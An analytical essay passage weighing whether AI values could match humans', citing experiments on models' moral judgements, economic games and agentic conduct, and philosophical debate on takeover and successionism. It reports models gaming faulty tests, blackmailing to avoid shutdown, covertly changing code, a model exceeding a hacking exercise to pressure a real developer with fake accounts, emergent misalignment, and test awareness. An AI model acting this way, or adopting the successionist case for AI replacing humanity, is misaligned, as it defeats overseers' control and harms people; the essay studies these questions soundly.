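People who fear AI takeover can make the opposite mistake of idealising humans. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Losing the Future* that humans "would presumably choose" a future with consciousness, happiness and people who care about one another. People may choose that after centuries of careful thought, but it is less clear that whoever controls advanced AI will think for that long or act on the result. An obedient AI can also serve a selfish owner. Barnett (2023) argues in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that aligning an AI is a different goal from making sure that AI development goes ethically.

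The picture of the AI can also be unfairly bleak. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, worries that constant talk of paperclip maximisers biases the comparison. A paperclip maximiser has a single goal, never has enough resources and makes the same object forever. An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty might be quite different, especially if it didn't pursue them to extremes. Giving it some direct concern for what others value could also prevent much of the loss of value.

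Carlsmith points out that the theoretical case for fragility applies between humans too. If small differences in values lead to very different futures under extreme optimisation, then your neighbour's ideal future might be almost worthless to you. When he pictures the futures that various people would choose on reflection, though, he expects many to be pretty great by his own standards. But one commenter in the thread under Soares's essay found the reasoning that leads some people to hedonic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, "deeply horrifying", and expected that human reflection would leave little special concern for weak creatures that happen to exist already. Christiano doubted that people would discard 99% of their kindness if they had time to think.

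In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson extends the same difficulty to future generations. He argues that if nobody can predict what a mind will want after further training or selection, this should condemn our own descendants too, because culture will keep changing their values. A commenter replied that people who love fun can deliberately raise others who love it, whereas random changes to an engine's blueprint will wreck the engine. That is a fair answer for changes that people choose, but much cultural change is unplanned, and a realistic picture of human control has to include it.

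A fair comparison would therefore use the humans likely to hold power and the AI systems likely to seize it. Suppose the best achievable future scores 100 and a pessimist expects real human control to reach only 20. An AI that seized power would then need to average 20 to match that. Christiano's rough guess of 25% would be enough if aligned AI would score the full 100. But that guess was very uncertain, and a low opinion of humans doesn't make it more reliable.

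## What do experiments show about the values of AI systems?

Davidson gave no measurements to support his impression that AI systems are kinder and less selfish than people. Other researchers have given people and models the same moral dilemmas and economic games, and have tested whether models cheat when a task gives them an incentive to. Models usually do well on questions about right and wrong. Their behavior is more mixed, and it varies so much between models that no single figure for AI can be compared with one for humans.

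### Moral dilemmas

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares people's and models' responses to dilemmas, scored from 0 to 100 on criteria such as honesty, respect for persons and long-term benefit. People averaged 74.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83.1 and GPT-5 averaged 89.2. GPT-5's lead over people was widest on practical wisdom, where it scored 79 and they scored 59. But a high score shows only that a model can write a wise answer, and many people can write one without acting on it.

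Agreement with people is harder to interpret. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same choice as human voters on 62% to 88% of dilemmas, depending on the model, but these figures don't show who was right when they disagreed. Results also depend on how the question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o rarely endorsed diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The question "Should I...?" had often led the model to refuse to give advice. When Himmelreich asked instead whether the act was morally permissible, GPT-4o and three other models tended to endorse it.

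Models also rate people's motives more favorably than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, rated the doctor as more concerned for others and less self-interested than human participants did. For a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, Wu and Shi also compared the ratings with the model's internal activity. Its low ratings for malice matched the internal readings, but its ratings for duty and concern for others exceeded them. Some of this model's favorable view of the doctor therefore appeared only in its answers, which is roughly the gap between being kind and appearing kind that Davidson came to worry about.

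### Economic games

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small models that anyone can download on this and several other games. None matched the human level of giving. Some of the behaviour was also fragile. Reversing the order in which two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

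In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

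Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 early studies and found that models were mostly fairer or more cooperative than people in bargaining and cooperation games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37%. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and newer models do not follow a single pattern. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

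| Player | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in the final round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | about 37% (single-round games) | 10–20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% |

The overall figures are only roughly comparable. The human 37% comes from one-round games. The strongest models faced only programmed opponents, with one trial of each pairing, while the smaller models also played each other. But different opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, because it cooperated only about 2% of the time even when the other player had just cooperated.

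The final round is the most relevant to takeover because nobody can punish a defection there. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often than people do in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in it, although it had appeared fairly cooperative in the first nine rounds.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra the same questions about dividing treasure that 150 people had answered earlier. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items. In one version, the participant saw how much the other pirates valued each share and could swap with one of them. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. Three older models,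 including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

Some of that human generosity may have been carelessness, because people missed many good bargains. Even so, the games provide little evidence that AI is reliably less selfish than people. The models were good at finding deals that suited everyone, but they were much less consistent when being kind meant giving something up.

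### Conduct under pressure

A model working as an agent takes actions such as writing and running code and sending messages, with little supervision. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave seven models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, programming tasks with five tests each. One test contradicted the written instructions, for example by treating 1900 as a leap year, so no honest solution could pass all five. Each agent's prompt stated that its first three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. An honest agent could leave the faulty test failing and explain why.

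When a scripted teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated by making the test pass without solving the task. The rate was 66.2% when the teammate admitted to cheating and claimed that everyone did it, and 55.7% when the teammate described reporting the problem honestly. In an earlier study from the same project, two models never cheated and one always did.

Ozer and colleagues had no human group, so their figures cannot show whether people would have cheated less. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, cited by Affonso, AI agents went along with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, while human agents went along with 42%. This may reflect excessive obedience more than a tendency to lie. An AI that lies because its user asked it to would not be an obvious candidate for seizing power, unlike one that lies to get its own way.

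Models can also recognise harm and go ahead anyway. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had models trade internet memes in a simulated market. When they judged 92 memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful. When trading under pressure to survive, they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes, although more ethical agents tended to earn more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report that in simulated high-stakes work, leading models covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. In their earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

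### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The examples had nothing to do with politics or how AI should treat people. Yet the model's answers began to include praise for dictators, recommendations of crimes and claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

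The experiment's controls show that security holes in the training code were not enough to cause this effect, and that the apparent intention behind the code made the difference. Training on secure code did not have the effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when the examples presented the code as teaching material for a security course.

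Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data, including bad medical advice, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists several of these studies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, training on risky financial data raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that changing the judge or scoring threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability.

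Researchers still disagree about why narrow training on bad data can make a model broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that training on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same small part of the model's internal activity, which existed before that training. Blocking this activity during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding the same activity to a model without the extra training caused it. This fits the idea that models learn from human writing what a villain sounds like, and that narrow training can make them act like one.

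The original model did not talk this way until someone trained it on bad examples, so the experiments don't show that AI systems secretly hate people. They do suggest that a model's good character can be fragile, and that developers can damage it without meaning to. Repairing it may be harder than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the damaged models passed the standard tests after further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, but they still behaved badly at a low rate on prompts that resembled the insecure code.

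### Do models have preferences of their own?

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models value without asking them directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they gave models many choices between two outcomes and looked for a scale of values that would explain the answers. To compare different goods, such as lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

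Here N is the quantity of the good, U is the value the model appears to place on that quantity, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit its answers. Because of the logarithm, each further life adds less value than the one before. The exchange rate between two goods is calculated by finding quantities with equal U. For example, if a is 1 for two countries but b is 0.7 higher for one of them, one life in that country counts for about two in the other.

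GPT-4o valued lives in the United States significantly less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan, though it might deny this if asked directly. The paper also reports cases in which models valued themselves above humans. If these were goals that a powerful AI would act on, they would be a strong reason not to trust it to rule.

But a pattern in forced choices does not necessarily reflect a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven newer models and found preferences just as orderly. The fitted scale predicted about 94% of the choices that had not been used to fit it. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country.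 Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance.

The models could write better when simply told to try hard. Texts written after that instruction won 76.8% of comparisons, while texts that would fund a generally harmful cause won only 40.5%. So the judges could detect extra effort, but the models' own rankings didn't lead them to make any. Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing quality, and they mention another study in which models' preferences did affect their advice about donations. Their result weakens the alarming reading of *Utility Engineering*, and it equally weakens the claim that a model's kind answers prove it has a motive to be kind.

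### What developers and reviewers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, quotes this along with a warning that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic had released. A more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

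In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, its next model of this class, had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. This behaviour included deception and cooperation with misuse. The scores compare models with earlier models, so they cannot show whether Mythos 5 behaves better than a person would.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a serious incident that a low average rate of misbehaviour had evidently not ruled out. It had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes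 one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic's August risk report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in the previous one, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training for good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. (Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted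 the review, but METR says that it made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.)

METR's reassurance depended on a limit on the models' capabilities, and an AI able to take over the world would by definition not have that limit. METR did not think the evidence about the models' values was enough to support the argument on its own.

### From a test to decisive power

In most of these tests, the model has nothing at stake. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) tells a model that it has some dollars and asks how many it will give away, but the dollars aren't real, whereas a person who is generous in a laboratory usually goes home with less money. An AI with decisive power would have real resources to gain and nobody able to stop it, and researchers can't safely test a model in that position. An AI that had seized power would also be unusual, since the seizure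 is evidence about its values.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers revisited the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A model's belief that it is in a test can also make bad behaviour look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

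Experiments on current models also may not predict how models will behave after future training. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

Good conduct is still some evidence of good values, because a model with bad values is somewhat more likely to fail a test. For example, say a model is thought equally likely to have decent or bad values. A decent one would pass a test 95% of the time, and a bad one 80% of the time, because it might recognise the test or have learned to give acceptable answers. A pass then raises the chance of decent values from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Further passes would add less evidence than one might hope, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones.

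Evidence from ordinary use and from very large samples is harder to dismiss. After finding the four break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe. If current models were hostile to people and careless about hiding it, Anthropic should have found more such cases.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he imagines choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after idealised reflection and those a median human would reach. He calls it "a pretty close call" but would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about the alignment of future systems.

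## If AI values were no worse than ours, would takeover matter less?

Suppose the parity claim is true. A short argument leads from there to indifference:

1. The long-run future would be worth as much under AI as under humans.
2. Only the value of the long-run future matters.
3. So there is no point in preventing an AI takeover.

Barnett comes close to this argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. People who worry about the far future usually rank extinction among the worst possible events, because an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind. Barnett replies that an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so the asteroid argument doesn't carry over. But he does not accept the second premise, because he also cares about people alive today.

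### Equal in the likeliest case, or on average?

The first premise is about averages, and people can easily confuse it with the weaker belief that AI would probably rule as well as we do. If an empty universe is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 100, suppose a human-run future is worth 40. A reader of the arguments for parity is 90% confident that an AI-run future would also be worth 40, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would care about almost nothing of value, which would make its future worth 5. She holds the weaker belief, but the average of her estimates is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5, so by her own estimates a takeover would reduce the expected value of the future by 3.5.

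| Credence in each value of an AI-run future | Average | Expected loss from takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% in 40, 10% in 5 | 36.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% in 40, 50% in 5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| One third each in 5, 40 and 75 | 40 | 0 |

A loss of 3.5 is nearly 9% of the human-run future's value. On this scale, it is as bad as a 9% chance that an asteroid ends everything, which most people would treat as an emergency.

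Only the last row of the table shows parity. Parity requires some chance that AI would do much better than people, large enough to cancel the chance that it would do much worse. A low opinion of humans allows for this, because a human future worth 40 could be greatly improved on, but it gives no reason to expect that AI would improve on it. If Yudkowsky is even partly right that value is fragile, an AI future worth 5 is much more likely than one worth 75.

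Still, suppose she has good reasons for equal credence in all three. Her expected loss is then zero, and the case for preventing a takeover has to rest on other grounds. (One is that keeping humans in charge for now preserves the ability to correct course.)

### What a tie leaves over

The second premise is too strong even for a strict impartial consequentialist, who judges acts only by the total value of their outcomes and gives nobody's interests extra weight. That total includes the people alive today. If the long-run future would be exactly as good with a takeover as without one, but a takeover would kill eight billion people, those deaths would make the takeover worse overall, and she should want to prevent it.

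However, the tie has to be very close. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and 100-year lifetimes, 500 trillion people would be born. The eight billion people alive today are less than 0.002% of that. If she thought the AI-run future was even 0.01% better, the gain would outweigh every death in the takeover. Nobody can estimate the value of the far future that precisely, so her view on whether to let everyone die would depend on tiny changes in a guess.

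Some people will take this as a reason to distrust the guess, and others to reject the theory. Most moral views give the living more weight than she does.

### The people now alive

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction is bad. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as future generations, art, unfinished science and perhaps the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons.

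The parity claim is relevant only to the further losses. An AI civilisation might finish the science and fill the galaxy with happy minds, but that would not help the people it had killed. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and thinks a violent extinction would be horrendous. So Torres could fully accept the parity claim without losing any reason to prevent a lethal takeover. Such an extinction might also hurt its victims in a way that other disasters don't, because they could not console themselves, as people in trouble often do, that it is not the end of the world.

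Torres also warns that people who agree "human extinction" would be terrible may mean different things by it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI that had killed every member of our species. Someone using that definition could sincerely promise to prevent human extinction and still not mind a lethal takeover.

Appeals to people now alive have critics of their own. Barnett argues that, without radical life extension, everyone now alive will die over the next several decades anyway, and that their dying all at once would not be far worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if advanced AI could also cure ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it went well, their death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old,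 which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom then allows for safety research to reduce the risk while people wait. The best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, because about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

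Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this exclusive focus on the living very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the vast number of people who might live in the far future. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that counting life-years misdescribes the living too, because it leaves out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand.

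Bostrom's calculation is about when to build superintelligence, and it doesn't support indifference to takeover. In his model, annihilation is the bad outcome, and each percentage point cut from the risk at launch adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. Anyone who accepts his figures should therefore strongly favor any safety work that doesn't cause delay.

Concern for people now alive gives us less reason to resist an AI takeover if it kills nobody. Such a takeover might still ruin their prospects by leaving them without an income or anything worthwhile to do. But if the AI kept everyone healthy, rich and occupied with worthwhile things, any objection would have to rest on something other than concern for them.

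### Who could reasonably object?

Contractualism, in the form associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle have to come from individuals, on their own behalf. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

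- it would prevent millions of people from being born
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation
- it would cause existing people pain or death
- it would involve various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, because people who are never born are not there to object and civilisation is not a person.

This makes the quality of the AI's civilisation almost irrelevant, because the victims would have the same complaint whether the AI went on to make paperclips or symphonies. The survival of civilisation under AI can hardly count in favour of killing everyone if the loss of civilisation can't count against it.

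But Finneron-Burns's account also permits some extinctions that many people would hate. Torres quotes her as saying that extinction would not be wrong if it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone in the world to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if the AI used honest arguments and people chose freely, but if it manipulated them, they would have a complaint.

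Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. If they are right, extinction is worse than Finneron-Burns allows. But this would not obviously strengthen the case against takeover, because the minds an AI civilisation would create are also possible beings. If those minds' claims counted too, we would again have to compare the human and AI futures, which are equally good according to the parity claim.

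A strict consequentialist would reject this approach because she counts a happy life that never happens as a loss, even if nobody exists to suffer it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if AI minds could live equally happy lives, the consequentialist would not mind whether humans or AIs lived them.

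### Taking power by force or deceit

People can object to how a ruler got power without thinking that they would rule any better themselves. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach's power doesn't disempower the players, because they have agreed to it. An AI that seized power by force or deceit would not have this consent. It also matters whom the AI displaced. Bales remarks that fewer people would object to a cruel dictator losing control than to a democracy losing it.

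Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, which holds that you are unfree if someone could interfere arbitrarily with your choices, even if they never do. A pet with a kind owner may roam the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Citizens of a working democracy can challenge their government and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they could do neither to a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that the risk of superintelligence is a reason to halt research that might produce it.

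Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope God does not exist, since God could also interfere at will. Luck suggests that we shouldn't want complete freedom. In one of the paper's cases, humanity has been corrupted by AI-made luxuries and decides to protect its pleasures by attacking every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could stop this would be better than one that could only obey. Parents also dominate their children, and childhood would be worse if they didn't.

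This is a fair objection to Sparrow's claim that friendly AI would be disastrous, but it does little to support someone who believes only that AI values would be no worse than ours. Luck defends an agent that interferes only for the right reasons and otherwise leaves people as free as possible. An AI whose values were merely no worse than ours would not meet that standard. Few people think a neighbour of average decency may take over their affairs, and being very clever would not give the neighbour that right. Luck is not particularly confident that even a friendly superintelligence would meet the standard.

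For a strict consequentialist, force and deceit matter only through their effects, such as fear, injuries and broken trust. If a coup and its alternative had equally good effects overall, she would have no further complaint about the coup. But she might still refuse to help one. A commenter under Barnett's essay put indifference to human replacement in the same category as committing crimes for utilitarian reasons. Another described ordinary moral rules as approximations to utilitarianism for people with imperfect information. Someone who thinks she has found a rare case where seizing the world would be harmless is probably mistaken, so even a consequentialist has reason to follow a rule against doing so.

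### Caution about outcomes that nobody can undo

Some people would prefer a certain 40 to the gamble between 5, 40 and 75, which also averages 40, because the gamble carries a one-in-three chance of near-total loss. Richard Pettigrew (2022) defends this kind of caution in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* with the example of a birdwatcher. She can visit one reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve averages 50, and each new species gives her the same pleasure as the last, but choosing the first seems quite reasonable.

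The theory he uses, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. Ordinary expected value uses the probability itself. A cautious person uses something smaller, such as its square. In the three-way gamble she is sure of 5, has a two-thirds chance of at least 35 more, and has a one-third chance of 35 on top of that:

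5 + (2/3)² × 35 + (1/3)² × 35 ≈ 24.4

So a certain 40 beats the gamble by more than 15 points, although the averages are equal.

But the value of human rule is also uncertain, rather than a fixed 40. Human rule might lead to a flourishing civilisation, or to a tyranny that advanced technology made permanent. If it were equally likely to be worth 5, 40 or 75, the formula would give it 24.4 as well, and caution would favour neither side. If human rule were the riskier of the two, caution would favour AI.

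Pettigrew himself uses caution to reach a much stranger conclusion, that a sufficiently risk-averse person might do better to hasten a painless extinction than to prevent one. Efforts to secure a long and happy future also make a long and miserable one slightly more likely, because they may make the future long without making it happy. In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he stays agnostic about whether to accept this argument or decide that one of its assumptions is wrong.

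Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, answer that people who fear a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious one is, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making good or middling futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Likewise, someone who fears human tyranny can try to prevent it directly, without leaving the world to an AI that might be worth 5.

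A strict consequentialist who maximises expected value would give no weight to caution here, because on her scale a fall from 40 to 5 is as large as a rise from 40 to 75. Anyone who thinks the fall is worse than that should assign the worse outcome a value below 5, which would bring back an expected loss.

### What doubt about humans can reasonably change

If H is the value of a human-run future and A is the average value of a future run by an AI that took over, preventing a takeover adds H − A in long-run value. Thinking worse of humans lowers our estimate of H, and therefore of this benefit, but it doesn't change how much people gain by raising A.

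Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover, and an AI that took over would be equally likely to produce a future worth 40 or one worth 5, so A is 22.5. One project would cut the chance of takeover to 8%. Another would raise the chance that an AI that took over had the better values from 50% to 60%.

| Value of a human-run future | Gain from making takeover less likely | Gain from improving the AI's values |
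| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A person who thought human rule worth 40 would rate the projects equally. If she lowered that to 25, she would have a strong reason to shift effort to work on the AI's values. These figures cover only long-run value and leave out deaths, consent and freedom, which would strengthen the case for prevention in both rows.

Some projects make AIs both less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to create a good future if they succeed. In Forethought's note, Davidson expects training coding AIs in a simulated firm to have both effects.

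Doubt about the kind of people who seize power has a different effect from doubt about everyone. Suppose a plural society is worth 40 and there is a 5% chance that a small group uses AI to take over. If their rule would be worth 30, the expected loss is 0.5. If it would be worth 10, the expected loss is 1.5, close to the 1.75 from AI takeover in the example when human rule is worth 40. Preventing human coups then deserves much more attention, but the AI danger is no smaller. Davidson's work fits this pattern. He lists AI-enabled human coups as one of his two main recent subjects, and in his note he still calls AI takeover a serious risk.

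*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, calls humans "selfish, close-minded, incompetent". It still counts catastrophe from misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power among the main dangers, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either.

Others do leave the field. One commenter thanked Barnett for his essay and gave misaligned AI "not being clearly bad" as one reason for moving from AI safety towards animal welfare. The commenter wanted advanced AI to maximise total happiness, whoever enjoyed it. If someone has that goal and really expects AI to do as well as people, the move is a reasonable change of priorities rather than complacency.

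## Who says that AI should replace humanity?

People who stop caring whether AI takes over may turn to other problems. Successionists go further and think it acceptable or even desirable for AI to replace humanity. A few of them think badly of people, but the best-known ones mostly start from a high opinion of what AI could become, and several add that nobody can prevent AI from replacing us.

### From "mind children" to "speciesism"

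In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early version of the view that AI should replace humanity. He imagined a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but said this would not be oblivion. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he summarises his next book, *Robot*, which predicted that machines would match human intelligence in less than fifty years. He considers this nearly inevitable because every step towards it would benefit the people who make, sell and use the machines. He isn't much alarmed that robots could quickly "displace us from existence", because he sees them as "ourselves in more potent form". He thinks people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

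Moravec hopes humanity will have a comfortable retirement before AI replaces it. People could build "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, as some grown-up children look after elderly parents. But he thinks the future belongs to "wild" intelligences that humans do not constrain.

Comparing Moravec's robots to children makes the replacement of humanity sound gentler than it is. Parents die whether or not they have children, but the robots would be the reason humans disappeared. Accepting that your children will outlive you is therefore different from accepting that robots will replace you.

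By 2015 the idea had reached people with the money to act on it. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued about it with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party that year. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that MIT professor Max Tegmark later recalled Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution".

Musk gave his own account this month in an interview with Tablet magazine, translated into Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He says he told Page that the future must contain humans, not only machine consciousness, and that Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Musk asked which team Page was on. He says this was the last straw, because Google then had most of the world's best AI researchers and its head did not seem to care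 whether humanity survived. He helped found OpenAI as a counterweight.

Tegmark's phrases show Page welcoming digital life, which is compatible with wanting humans to live alongside it. The indifference to human survival is Musk's impression, and Musk is explaining why he founded a rival. (Whether AI could have a moral status that would justify the charge of speciesism is a separate question.)

### Sutton and humanity's track record

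Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, gives the most explicit argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he lays out four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
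3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed today's humans, and he encourages people to think positively about it. Parents can produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers who understood it could change it deliberately, and their AIs could go on to design others. Sutton ranks this shift from reproduction to design with the formation of stars and the origin of life. He says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something horrifying.

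Sutton also relies openly on doubt about humanity. He says people's feelings about change depend on how good they think things are now. He thinks things are "pretty bad", and that humanity has not had "a super good track record". He adds that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, which suggests they have less to lose than they think.

Patel replies, convincingly, that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have thought the tsar was doing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. Humanity's poor record is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that AI would be better. Patel also doubts that seeing AIs as our descendants is much of a reason to give them power, since the Nazis were human too and we wouldn't want to hand power to a generation of them.

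Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Landymore describes another occasion, when Sutton noted that most species go extinct and said that if humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." That condition is doubtful, and nothing in the four steps supports it.

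### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Sigal Samuel describes the symposium in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

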